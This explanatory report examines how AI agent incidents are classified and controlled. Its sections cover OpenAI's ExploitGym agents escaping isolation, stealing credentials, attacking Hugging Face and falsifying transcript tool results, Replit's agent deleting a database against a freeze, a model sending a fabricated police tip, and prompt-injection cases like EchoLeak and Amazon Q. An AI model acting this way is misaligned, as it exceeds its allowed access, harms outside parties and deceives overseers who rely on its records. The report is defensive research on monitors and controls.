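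The broken isolation in July is harder to classify. There was literally a gap between policy and system, since the policy required isolation and the system did not provide it. But the cause was a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, and if every such flaw counted as policy drift, the class would include most of computer security.

On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that an ExploitGym run did not need to stop, although they had learned that its agents were using the package server as a message board and a route into the network. This was policy drift if the approved policy required them to stop the run, or a poor decision within the policy if they had authority to grant an exception. OpenAI does not say which was the case.

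### Who noticed what, and when

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal OpenAI team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads staff to the ExploitGym run, which continues |
| 5 July | After the outage, responders find that agents have taken over the package server, and switch it off |
| 11 July | The attack on Hugging Face's servers begins |
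| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing which model was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity leads OpenAI to stop the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |
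| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion about two days after it began. Its monitoring uses a language model to separate real signals from routine security data, and Hugging Face says that several of these signals combined revealed the attack. It then had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The commercial models it tried first refused because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator submitting attack commands from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines.

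OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to connect it to its own agents, although it had received earlier warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of them could have prompted an earlier response. The June alert worked as a detective control should, leading staff to the right run two weeks before the attack, but it could protect Hugging Face only if someone acted on it. The leaders responsible for incident response also did not know the message board was significant when testing resumed on 7 July.

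The later alert shows how much agents can do while staff investigate. It came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read the 956 secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool, and created another administrator account.

Even the attribution depended partly on luck. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

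The attack declined partly because many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped simultaneously at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. METR suspects that an outside process ended their runs but does not know why, and no one has established that detection played a role.

The agents also falsified parts of the transcripts that investigators were working from. METR found false tool results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, which made an agent appear to run one command while it ran another. Those it found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says that no manipulation it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, which may be different records from the transcripts METR examined.

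### Delay in other cases

Notification took much longer in a case involving a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access took place on 18 June 2026, OpenAI knew of it in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days after the access and at least ten days after OpenAI knew. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI gave notice on the day it made the connection, and Hugging Face had already found the intrusion itself. An organisation whose own monitoring misses an intrusion has to wait for the agent's operator to discover and report it.

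Manifold Security keeps a ledger of 59 public incidents, with a median of 70 days between the first action and disclosure. The count is a security vendor's own and excludes incidents that were never made public. The median also doesn't measure how long detection took, since a company may find an incident within an hour and investigate it for months before publishing anything.

The time from first action to disclosure also depends on which action counts as the first. Hugging Face's disclosure came five days after the attack on its servers began, but 51 days after OpenAI's agents first reached the internet through the package server. A useful record would give separate dates for the first unauthorised act, the first alert, the first effective response, the notice to the victim and the public disclosure.

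### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI disabled ExploitGym, shut down the research model and removed the package server from the research containers. Its longer-term changes include all three kinds of control, and some are still in development.

| Control | Kind | Evidence of effect in OpenAI's report |
|---|---|---|
| Outbound connections only to approved destinations, with no indirect internet access for high-risk work | Preventive | No measurement |
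| Virtual-machine sandboxes with two independent layers of network isolation | Preventive | No measurement |
| Monitoring of models' reasoning and actions, with severe alerts paging staff at any hour | Detective | A retrospective claim that it would have given more than a day's warning |
| A pause if staff cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of a page | Corrective | No measurement |
| Tools to halt every evaluation of a given type | Corrective | No measurement |

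The pausing rule most directly addresses the failure of 27 June, because runs are now paused when there is uncertainty. OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If it had met both targets on 19 July, the runs would have paused by about 13:03, more than an hour and a half before agents read the secrets.

OpenAI's claim of a day's warning is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. However, OpenAI knew what to look for when it made this assessment, and it does not say how many false alarms the monitor raises. Anthropic's comparable monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 intrusion. METR's investigation does not test any of these changes, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards.

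OpenAI also ran preliminary experiments with the protections it uses in its products. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. With the instructions and surrounding software used in Codex, agents' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task could fall to less than 1 per cent of its previous level.

A hundredfold reduction may still not be enough when many agents run at once and can share what they find. If 1,000 of 20,000 agents (5 per cent) would attack such infrastructure without these protections, ten would still do so with them. In July, a single agent found the credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers.

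## How published threat lists sort the same cases

Parts of the Hugging Face intrusion fit three of the four classes, while the agents' message board fit none. Published lists of agent threats classify the same events differently. Some sort them by how the attack works or where in the system it takes effect, others by what the attacker wants or whether anyone told the agent to act. The choice of list affects which incidents an organisation counts and which fix it tries first.

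### OWASP's mixture of causes and outcomes

OWASP, an open community that publishes security guidance for software developers, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. According to OWASP (2025), more than 100 people contributed, and the reviewers included representatives of NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, gives examples for six of the ten categories.

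| Category | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Hidden prompts redirect the agent | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse | The agent turns legitimate tools to destructive ends | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | Leaked credentials extend the agent's reach | None |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Someone poisons a component that the agent loads | GitHub MCP exploit |
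| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Ordinary language ends in running code | AutoGPT |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Planted text changes later behaviour | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Forged messages misdirect groups of agents | None |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | False signals spread and do more damage as they go | None |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Polished explanations persuade people to approve harm | None |
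| ASI10 Rogue Agents | Misalignment, concealment and self-directed action | Replit |

The categories include a cause (poisoned memory), a weakness (insecure communication) and an outcome (unexpected code execution), so a single loss can fit several of them. In July 2025, an update to Amazon Q, a coding assistant, included a prompt telling the agent to delete files, shut down cloud servers and remove cloud data, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026). Amazon issued a fix two days later. Sotiropoulos and colleagues file the case under tool misuse, but an investigator who classified it by how the prompt arrived would file it under the supply chain.

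The mixture helps a team reviewing a new agent, because it reminds them of problems at every stage. It is less useful for statistics, because two companies could record the Amazon Q update in different rows and report different totals for the same event.

### Locating a threat in the system

Tallam's architecture divides what an agent's action touches into five planes: reasoning, network, identity, endpoint and data. On the reasoning plane, software compares the intended action with the agent's authority and with what has already happened in the session. The other four planes then carry out the decision with controls the company already owns, such as network filters. The reasoning plane can intervene at seven points, from when the agent forms a plan to when the audit record is written. Besides allowing or denying an action, it can pause or defer it, change its arguments, narrow the agent's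 permissions, refer the matter to a person or roll back an effect.

Tallam maps seven threats onto this layout. The first is indirect prompt injection, in which the agent retrieves material containing hostile text. The system can stop the attack when the agent forms its plan, if the plan needs authority the agent lacks. This check would catch an invoice telling the accounts-payable agent to add a supplier to the file. EchoLeak would have required a later check, because Copilot already had the authority to answer an employee's question. That check would have had to happen just before the answer reached the program that displayed it, and to take account of what Copilot had read.

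Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, object to sorting threats along any single dimension. Hostile text may enter through a tool, stay in memory and cause an unauthorised act much later, and a single label hides that path. They reviewed 66 studies and describe each threat with four sets of labels:

*T* = ⟨*S*, *B*, *P*, *A*⟩

*S* is the set of components or resources affected, *B* the boundaries through which hostile information or authority enters or spreads, *P* the security properties violated, and *A* the kinds of agent system in which researchers have tested the threat. EchoLeak might have these labels:

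- *S*: the retrieved material and the model's reasoning
- *B*: the boundary between outside email and Copilot, and the one between the displayed answer and the internet
- *P*: confidentiality
- *A*: a single agent

The Replit deletion is harder to describe this way because nothing hostile crossed any boundary. The affected resource was the database, and the agent violated its integrity and availability, but the only possible entry for *B* is the ordinary connection between the agent and the database.

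Each set can hold several labels, so an attack that involves both memory and tools can be labeled with both. However, the labels don't show the order of events or what caused them. If a threat has two affected components, two boundaries and two violated properties, the labels don't show which of the 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible combinations occurred. Order was important in the Hugging Face case because agents found users' credentials before they reached the company's own servers.

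The fourth set, *A*, records what researchers have tried, so an empty entry does not mean that a system is safe. Baek and colleagues used it to look for gaps in 22 studies that had released code, data or other materials, and in 11 benchmarks. Most tests covered prompts, memory and tools in single agents, and fewer covered long tasks, complex groups of agents or interactions with people. Baek and colleagues limit this finding to the studies they selected, but it places an intrusion by hundreds of cooperating agents in an area with few tests.

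### Sorting by the attacker's aim

In *ADR*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a system that detects attacks on AI agents at Uber, where it covers more than 7,200 computers and over 10,000 agent sessions a day. They group 17 attack techniques under five tactics, which are the attacker's goals. They then tested the detector on 302 tasks, 42 of which were malicious.

| Tactic | Techniques | Malicious tasks detected |
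|---|---|---|
| Initial access and execution | 6 | 13 of 19 |
| Permission abuse | 2 | 1 of 5 |
| Security control bypass | 3 | 5 of 5 |
| Reasoning and data manipulation | 4 | 5 of 9 |
| Operational impact | 2 | 4 of 4 |

The detector found 28 of the 42 and raised no false alarms on the 260 harmless tasks. It did worst on permission abuse, the tactic closest to capability misuse. Five permission-abuse tasks are too few for a reliable rate, but the result fits the earlier incidents, in which the harmful act often used a permission that worked.

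Li and colleagues also count how many of their 17 techniques other benchmarks cover. AgentDojo, which supplied most of the evidence on CaMeL, covers four, which is a reason not to take CaMeL's low attack rates as protection against agent threats in general. The comparison favours Li and colleagues' own benchmark, however, because they built it to cover all 17.

A scheme that sorts threats by the attacker's goal has trouble classifying harm that nobody intended. At Uber, the most common confirmed alerts involved credentials that had inadvertently left the company's network. None of the five tactics is named for leaks, although Li and colleagues put data leakage first among the risks they describe. They say their benchmark is not meant to reflect how often real incidents occur, and most kinds of attack were extremely rare at Uber.

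### The US definition of a control incident

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA (National Security Agency) and CISA (Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, guidance on incidents in which no outsider directs the agent. It gives ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents.

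The agencies define a control incident as one or more agents taking "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The compromised measures must define the task's scope or ensure human oversight, and they may be implicit. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take it.

A footnote confirms that the agencies exclude prompt injection. They classify an act as instructed if it results from an adversary's injected prompt or from a deliberate backdoor in the model, so they do not count it as the primary cause of a control incident.

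The agencies contrast this with the definition of a cybersecurity incident in US law, which centres on harm to an information system or a breach of security policy. A control incident originates from an AI system, whereas a cybersecurity incident targets an information system. One event can be both, as when OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's servers. A control incident can also occur outside computer security, for example if an agent moves machinery or makes a payment without authority.

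Self-approval fits the definition because it defeats a measure meant to ensure human oversight. Policy drift fits only in part. When the engineer forgot to restore the $5,000 limit, no agent had acted yet, so the wrong setting was at most what the agencies call a near-miss, an occurrence with a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident.

Because of the exclusion, the same mistake by an agent can be classified differently depending on who wrote the text that prompted it. A serious version of the calendar-invitation mistake in Cao and colleagues' benchmark could be a control incident because no adversary wrote the field that prompted it, but it could not be one if an attacker had written the same words.

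TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, criticises the exclusion and the guidance's focus on AI laboratories. By the article's count, four laboratories disclosed about 30 accounts of unauthorised actions between July and October, and about half of the incidents reached an outside party. None of the victims was training or evaluating an agent at the time. Mitiga sells security services to such companies, but the criticism of the intended audience is fair, because the agencies say only that their practices may also apply to organisations that deploy agents.

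The boundary could have legal consequences even though the practices are voluntary. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* predicts that the definitions will influence contracts, insurance questionnaires and the evidence parties demand in lawsuits. An insurance policy that covers control incidents might then not cover a loss from a vulnerability like EchoLeak.

### "Super Intelligence" and the unfinished overlays

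The guidance uses "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead of "AI". An executive order of 29 September 2026 requires US federal departments and agencies to make the substitution. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the order applies to official communications and non-statutory documents. NIST now also writes "Predictive SI" for ordinary predictive models, so the new term does not mean that a system has passed some threshold of ability. Older documents still use "AI", so anyone searching for federal guidance has to try both terms.

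The order also renamed NIST's project to tailor SP 800-53 to AI. The project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, records the change on 20 October 2026. An overlay selects and adjusts controls from the SP 800-53 catalogue for one kind of system. NIST proposes five overlays, two of them for agents, but the only draft the page lists is a January 2026 outline for predictive AI. Fourteen months after the concept paper, organisations that want to apply the catalogue to agents still have to adapt controls such as AC-5 (separation of duties) themselves.

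### Four cases in four schemes

Sotiropoulos and colleagues placed the Replit and EchoLeak cases in OWASP's list. The other placements below are inferences from the wording of each scheme. The Anthropic and Hugging Face incidents happened after OWASP published its list.

| Case | Four classes | OWASP | ADR framework | US control incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's deleted database | Misuse | ASI10 Rogue Agents | No clear match | Probably |
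| EchoLeak in Copilot | Exfiltration | ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Indirect prompt injection | No |
| Anthropic's test intrusions | Misuse, exfiltration and policy drift | ASI03 and ASI10 | No clear match | Probably |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Misuse, exfiltration and policy drift | ASI03 and ASI10 | Malicious agent collusion, if the agents are the adversary | Yes |

Some labels for the Replit case imply more about the agent than others. "Misuse" requires evidence only that the agent ran commands that broke Lemkin's freeze. "Rogue" suggests that the agent concealed something or had a will of its own, and the evidence for that is weak. Its false answer about the rollback may have come from missing documentation. Calling an agent rogue could also lead a company to the wrong repair, such as replacing the model. Replit's repair was to separate the databases.

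The deletion may not meet the US definition either, because the compromised measure has to be the operator's. Lemkin imposed the freeze as a customer, on an agent that Replit ran. If only Replit was the operator, the freeze might not qualify.

The classifications differ most on EchoLeak. OWASP's list and the ADR framework classify the hidden instruction itself as the threat. The US definition excludes the case because of that instruction, and the exfiltration class would include the case whether or not there was a hidden instruction.

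In the Anthropic cases, only the policy drift label records that the company wrongly believed its test machines were offline. None of OWASP's ten categories covers an organisation's mistakes about its own controls. An earlier NSA information sheet on agents, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, has a more suitable heading. According to ExecutiveGov, the sheet groups risks under privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. An open network connection would belong under design and configuration. The October definition covers an agent that exploits a misconfiguration, but it classifies the agent's act rather than the faulty set-up.

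The owners of the systems that ran the Anthropic model's malicious package suffered a supply-chain attack. OWASP's supply-chain category covers poisoned components that reach an agent, so it describes the victims' side of the incident better than Anthropic's side.

No scheme fully describes how the agents cooperated against Hugging Face. OWASP's categories for groups of agents involve forged messages and false signals, but many of the messages on the board were genuine and useful to the agents that read them. Collusion, one of the 17 ADR techniques, comes closer. The US definition allows for several agents acting together, but it leaves open whether an agent that followed another agent's message had received an instruction from an adversarial source.

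Agreement between the schemes is weak evidence that a category is sound, because the schemes are not independent. Li and colleagues drew on OWASP's guidance and on MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Baek and colleagues also consulted both.

### The case for sorting by cause

An organisation that knows what caused an incident can prevent other kinds of harm from the same cause. Injected text made Copilot leak data, and similar text could make the accounts-payable agent change a supplier's bank details. Keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans an agent's actions reduces both risks.

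Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* argues that similar incidents can also need different investigations. If an outsider planted an instruction, investigators have to find and remove it, then look for other victims. If the agent chose the act itself, they have to examine its task, training and limits. If investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion had stopped at the label "misuse", they would have had no reason to look at how OpenAI had trained the agents.

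NIST may build this distinction into SP 800-61, its general guidance on incident response. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, one part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The plan follows a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants, which NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises.

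Knowing the cause helps most when the harmful act looks like a permitted one. For example, if an agent follows an injected instruction to pay a known supplier early, the gate would allow the payment, but tracing the instruction to its source would show what went wrong.

### The case for sorting by harm

Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* describes an article, sponsored by the identity-security company BeyondTrust, that objects to the US exclusion because staff often have to act during an incident before they know its cause. At that point, investigators usually don't know the agent's intent and have only its identity, its permissions and a record of its actions. BeyondTrust has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells products that manage identities and permissions, but Anthropic's experience supports the objection. Anthropic revised its explanation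 of the test intrusions after two months, and the intrusions belonged to the same classes of harm under either explanation.

A control on the harmful act also works against causes that nobody foresaw. Uber's detector often raised its alert after a credential had left the company. Uber therefore added a check that scans each prompt for text resembling a credential and can block the prompt before the coding agent receives it. Of the 212 items it flagged, 206 were real credentials. The check works the same way whether an employee pasted the credential by mistake or an attacker tricked them into it.

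Suppose the company with the accounts-payable agent has 40 incidents in a year: 22 payments to unlisted accounts and 18 emails that disclose one supplier's data to another. Injected text caused six of the payments and eight of the emails, and model errors caused the rest. A perfect defence against injection would prevent 14 of the 40 incidents. A payee check would stop all 22 payments, even if nobody knew what had caused them. The emails would need a separate check on who may read the content.

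Sorting by harm is therefore the better starting point for deciding what a gate must block, while sorting by cause is more useful for deciding what to repair afterwards. An incident record can include both the harm and the cause, provided staff may enter "unknown" for the cause and correct it later. Eurasia Review proposes that reports of near-misses describe the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. Staff could fill in most of these before anyone had explained the agent's behaviour.

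### Threats outside the four classes

The four classes treat supply-chain compromise as a cause. If the Amazon Q prompt had led an agent to delete a user's files, the deletion would have been misuse and the tampered update its cause. This leaves a gap when the tampered component is the tool itself. Suppose the accounts-payable agent asks to pay a known supplier, the gate approves, and a compromised payment tool sends the money elsewhere. The agent stayed within its authority, so the loss is not capability misuse. The company has to verify the tool before installing it and compare the bank's record with the approved request.

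Poisoned memory is also a cause, and it can act long after the attack. According to Help Net Security, the Center for Internet Security warns that injected prompts can persist across sessions and reach other applications. For example, a supplier's email in March might lead the accounts-payable agent to save a note with a false bank account, which it uses for a payment in June. Ending the June session would not remove the note, so staff would have to search the agent's memory for it and check every payment made since March.

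The classes mostly miss resource exhaustion. Li and colleagues mention it as one way malicious tools can disrupt a business, but an agent can also cause it by accident. If the accounts-payable agent gets stuck and opens the same permitted invoice 50,000 times, it discloses nothing and avoids no approval, but it may slow the finance system for everyone else. This is misuse only if the policy limits how much the agent may consume. The policy could set a quota on calls, running time and computing costs for each job, which a gate could enforce.

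Any method that counts one act at a time misses how failures spread between agents. Help Net Security describes a demonstration called Morris II, in which a malicious email entered the database that an AI email assistant searched. The assistant then wrote further emails containing private information and the same malicious prompt. Each email that disclosed private information would count as exfiltration, but that label doesn't show how quickly the attack could grow. If every affected assistant passed the prompt to three new ones, the fifth round alone would affect 3⁵ = 243 assistants. Stopping the spread requires a limit on automatic messages between agents or a way to disconnect them quickly. The US guidance recommends restricting agents' communication to intended channels.

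Deception of users can also fall outside all four classes. Suppose the accounts-payable agent falsely tells the finance controller that goods have arrived, so she approves a $12,000 payment. She is independent of the agent, so this is not self-approval. The payment has the approval that the policy requires, so it may not count as misuse. OWASP's category for exploiting human trust fits the case better. The company could forbid the agent from giving approvers false information, but a gate could enforce that rule only by checking the agent's claim against the delivery records.

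When an agent deceives outsiders, it often commits capability misuse too, because nobody authorised the message. TechRadar reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026 and that it went undetected for 72 days. Recording only an unauthorised message would omit the most urgent fact for the police, that the tip was false.

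## What prevention and detection can guarantee, and how a system should say which it offers

A preventive control acts before an action runs, but it is not guaranteed to stop every forbidden action. OpenAI's Auto-review, for example, is preventive, yet it let through nearly one in ten overeager actions in OpenAI's own test. Computer-security theory covers what a guarantee requires and which rules no monitor can be guaranteed to enforce.

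### The reference monitor

In 1972, James Anderson wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The report described a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use a file, device or other resource. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

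- every access must pass through it
- nothing it controls can tamper with it
- it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely

The accounts-payable gate would fail the first requirement if the agent could also pay through the bank's website. GitHub Copilot failed the second because, in a flaw Wiz described, the agent could edit the setting that required approval. Auto-review cannot meet the third because a language model's answer depends on all the text it receives, and nobody can test every possible text.

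A fixed rule that compares a payee with the supplier file is small enough to test. However, its guarantee also depends on the file, because an agent that can add a supplier can change which payments the rule allows without changing the rule itself.

### What a monitor can enforce by halting a run

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider asked which rules a monitor can enforce if it watches one run of a program, does not know what the program will do next, and can only let the program continue or halt it.

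A run is a sequence of events *e*₁, *e*₂, *e*₃ and so on. A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it has already done so by some event *e*ₙ, and no later event can undo the violation. "Never pay an account outside the supplier file" is a safety property, because the first such payment breaks the rule whatever happens next.

Schneider proved that this kind of monitor can enforce only safety properties. The argument runs as follows:

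1. To stop a forbidden run, the monitor has to halt it after some opening.
2. The monitor has seen only that opening, so it would halt every other run that began the same way.
3. If any of those other runs would have been permitted, the monitor has wrongly cut it off.
4. The opening must therefore already be beyond repair, which is the definition of a safety property.

"Pay every valid invoice eventually" is not a safety property, because the agent could still make a missing payment later. Halting the agent would only ensure that it never did.

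A monitor can't directly enforce rules about information flow because it observes only one run, and checking these rules requires comparing several possible runs. For example, whether an email to supplier A reveals supplier B's prices depends on whether the email would have been different if B's prices had been different. A gate can instead enforce a stricter safety property, such as refusing all email to A after the agent reads B's invoice. This prevents the leak by email but also blocks harmless messages.

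Schneider's result sets an upper limit on what a monitor can enforce. A monitor may still fail to enforce a safety property if it can't observe the relevant events or can't stop them in time.

### Monitors that alter actions

In *Edit Automata* (2005) and later work, Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker studied monitors that can also suppress or insert actions. These monitors can enforce some rules that are not safety properties.

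Suppose the company requires a ledger entry for every payment, and the agent normally pays first and writes the entry afterwards. The run then breaks the rule from the time of the payment until the agent writes the entry. A monitor that can only halt the agent must either block the payment, which stops legitimate work, or allow it, which risks an unrecorded payment. An editing monitor can withhold the payment until the agent writes the entry, then release both.

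This works only if the agent can continue without the bank's reply while the monitor withholds the payment. Once the payment has gone out, the monitor can't suppress it.

Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, a format for writing and applying rules for agents, lets a policy do a simple form of editing as well as allow or deny an action. The policy can return "transform", which replaces the proposed content with an altered version, such as a redacted message.

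### Applying the limits to the four classes

For capability misuse, a monitor can enforce limits on payees, amounts and commands if the request contains the information the rule checks. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* describes an agent that encounters a subscription renewal while processing an approved invoice. An employee would recognise a new commitment and refer it to someone else, but an agent might infer that renewing supports its task and try to pay. If the supplier is on file and the price is $900, the renewal would look like an ordinary payment to the accounts-payable gate. The gate could catch it only if every request had to include a purchase order to check.

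For exfiltration, the monitor has to use a stricter substitute of the kind just described. An organisation can therefore guarantee that nothing labelled confidential leaves through a particular tool, but it cannot guarantee that no confidential information leaves.

For self-approval, one safety property is that the agent makes no payment above $5,000 without an unused approval from the controller for exactly that payment. A gate can enforce this if the agent cannot use the controller's identity. However, no event in the run shows whether the controller understood the request.

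Policy drift is the hardest to prevent at the gate, because the gate enforces whatever policy it holds. If the limit has drifted to $50,000, a $20,000 payment breaks no rule in that policy. A signature check can keep out an unapproved file, but finding other drift requires comparing permissions, as described earlier.

### Why reversibility decides what detection is worth

Suppose the accounts-payable agent attempts 1,000 unauthorised payments of $2,000 each. The gate stops 92 per cent, close to the share of bypass attempts that Jing's complete system stopped. The other 80 are duplicate payments to suppliers on file, so they pass the payee check. A clerk checks the bank statement in the evening, which allows the company to recover 90 per cent of those. Now suppose the agent makes 1,000 attempts to send confidential files to outsiders, with a gate of the same quality.

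| | Payments | Disclosed files |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stopped by the gate | 920 | 920 |
| Passed | 80 | 80 |
| Recovered after detection | 72 | About 0 |
| Remaining harm | 8 payments, or $16,000 | About 80 disclosures |

If *N* is the number of attempts, *p* the share prevented and *r* the share of the rest recovered, the number of lasting harms is:

*N*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)

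The two controls are almost equally valuable for payments. The company would lose $160,000 with the gate alone and $200,000 with the clerk alone. For disclosed files, the clerk alone would not reduce the 1,000 disclosures at all. To reduce them to eight without any recovery, the gate would have to stop 99.2 per cent of attempts.

The recovery rate, *r*, is the share of payments the company finds multiplied by the share of those it can still get back, and it depends on how quickly the company finds them. If the company finds 95 per cent and recovers 95 per cent of those, *r* is about 90 per cent. If it finds the same payments a month later and can recover only a fifth of them, *r* falls to 19 per cent and the loss rises from $16,000 to about $130,000.

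Detection is still useful when *r* is zero, because one fault often causes repeated harm. If a fault discloses 10 files a day, finding it after one day rather than eight limits the damage to 10 files rather than 80. The calculation above leaves out this benefit because it fixes the number of attempts in advance.

An organisation should therefore place its strictest preventive controls on acts it cannot undo. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), based on a year of authorised attacks on deployed agents, similarly recommends approval requirements that tighten as acts become harder to reverse and affect more people or systems.

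### Labels in AWS, ISO and OWASP

AWS Control Tower, which Amazon's cloud customers use to apply common rules across many accounts, has preventive, detective and proactive controls. Preventive controls use permission policies to deny actions. Detective controls report resources that break a rule. Proactive controls work with CloudFormation, Amazon's tool for building infrastructure from a template, and check each resource before the tool creates it.

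A proactive control is also preventive under the definitions used here, but the separate label identifies where the check takes place. An agent that creates a resource directly through a service's own interface avoids the CloudFormation check. The preventive controls also have a gap, because many of them rely on service control policies, which do not restrict an organisation's management account.

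ISO/IEC 27002:2022, an international catalogue of 93 security controls, classifies each control as preventive, detective, corrective or a combination of these. Segregation of duties is preventive, logging is detective, and data leakage prevention is both. A combined label suits a catalogue that covers many products, but a company that buys a leakage filter needs to know whether its own installation holds messages or only raises alerts.

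OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* describes a standard for how agent platforms expose hooks, which are points where other software can intervene, and how policies act through them. OWASP (2026) announced its donation to the project in September as a step towards practical enforcement while agents run. A hook makes prevention possible, but the control is preventive only if the platform waits for the policy decision and blocks the call if the policy denies it. The control covers only the tool calls that pass through the hook.

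The standard has the same initials as Microsoft's Agent Control Specification. A supplier that claims "ACS support" should say which one it means.

### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

Microsoft released the free Agent Governance Toolkit on 2 April 2026 (*Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, 2026). Its four main parts are a policy engine, an identity system for agents, an isolated environment for running them, and monitoring. A table in Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* matches six threats to controls in each part. Three of its rows, slightly shortened here, are the closest to this report's threat classes.

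| Threat | Policy engine | Identity system | Isolated environment | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability escalation | Rules and explicit denials | Limited trust and delegation | Separate levels of privilege | Detection of unusual calls |
| Data exfiltration | Policy and tool controls | Checks on other agents | Sandbox | Alerts on unusual transfers |
| Rogue behaviour | Denial or approval | Reduced or revoked trust | Kill switch | Limits on errors and detection of spreading failures |

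The table does not label the controls as preventive or detective, so readers have to infer that a policy denial comes before an action, that a transfer alert probably comes after it, and that a kill switch is corrective for anything the agent has already done.

The table has no row for self-approval or policy drift. It lists approval only as a remedy, although the threat model elsewhere includes the risk that people may approve unsafe acts under time pressure. Policy drift does appear in a list of the toolkit's weak points. A company could fill in the whole table without asking who can approve an agent's acts or who can change its rules.

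Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* substantially narrows the claim in the exfiltration row. It gives the example of a policy that allows an agent to read a customer database and to post on Slack. The agent could publish the customer list because the toolkit checks each action separately. "Do not post to Slack after reading the customer database" is a safety property, so Schneider's result does not explain the gap. A gate that kept a record of the first action could enforce the rule, and Microsoft says it is building policies that cover sequences of actions.

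The audit log records what the agent attempted and whether the toolkit allowed it, but not whether the action succeeded outside the toolkit. To confirm that a payment went through, the company would still need to check the bank's statement.

Microsoft lists further risks that remain even when the toolkit works. A policy can be valid in form but too permissive, an outside tool can cause harm within its permitted scope, and an agent can keep a credential from one task while it does another. The PocketOS deletion involved a similar leftover token.

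### Governed in name only

The most serious warning in the threat model is that the toolkit allows every action if nobody loads a policy. In Microsoft's example, a developer adds the toolkit to an agent but forgets to load the policy files, and the dashboard shows the agent as "governed" although no rule is in force. Periculo, an outside security company, identified this problem.

The behaviour is easy to misunderstand because the toolkit "fails closed" (denies by default) if an error occurs while it is evaluating a policy, but not if a policy is missing. Microsoft advises companies to use strict mode, which denies anything that no rule allows, and provides commands that show which policies the toolkit has loaded.

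Another way to bypass a rule that forbids a tool by name is to register the same tool under a different name. With strict mode on, the toolkit blocks the unfamiliar name.

A missing policy is a form of policy drift, because the system enforces none of the approved rules. The $5,001 trial payment described earlier would reveal the problem at once, because the gate would let it through.

### Which version the warning covers

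Microsoft's limitations document, which contains the warning, refers to version 4.0 as a future release, so the warning may not be accurate for later versions. NuGet, a package registry for Microsoft's .NET platform, listed version 4.0.0 on 29 May 2026, and *Agent Governance Toolkit*, an assessment by the consultancy Rubinlake, mentions 4.1.0. Microsoft describes these releases as a public preview, so details can still change. PyPI (2026) lists an early test release of version 5.0's policy layer, dated 2 June.

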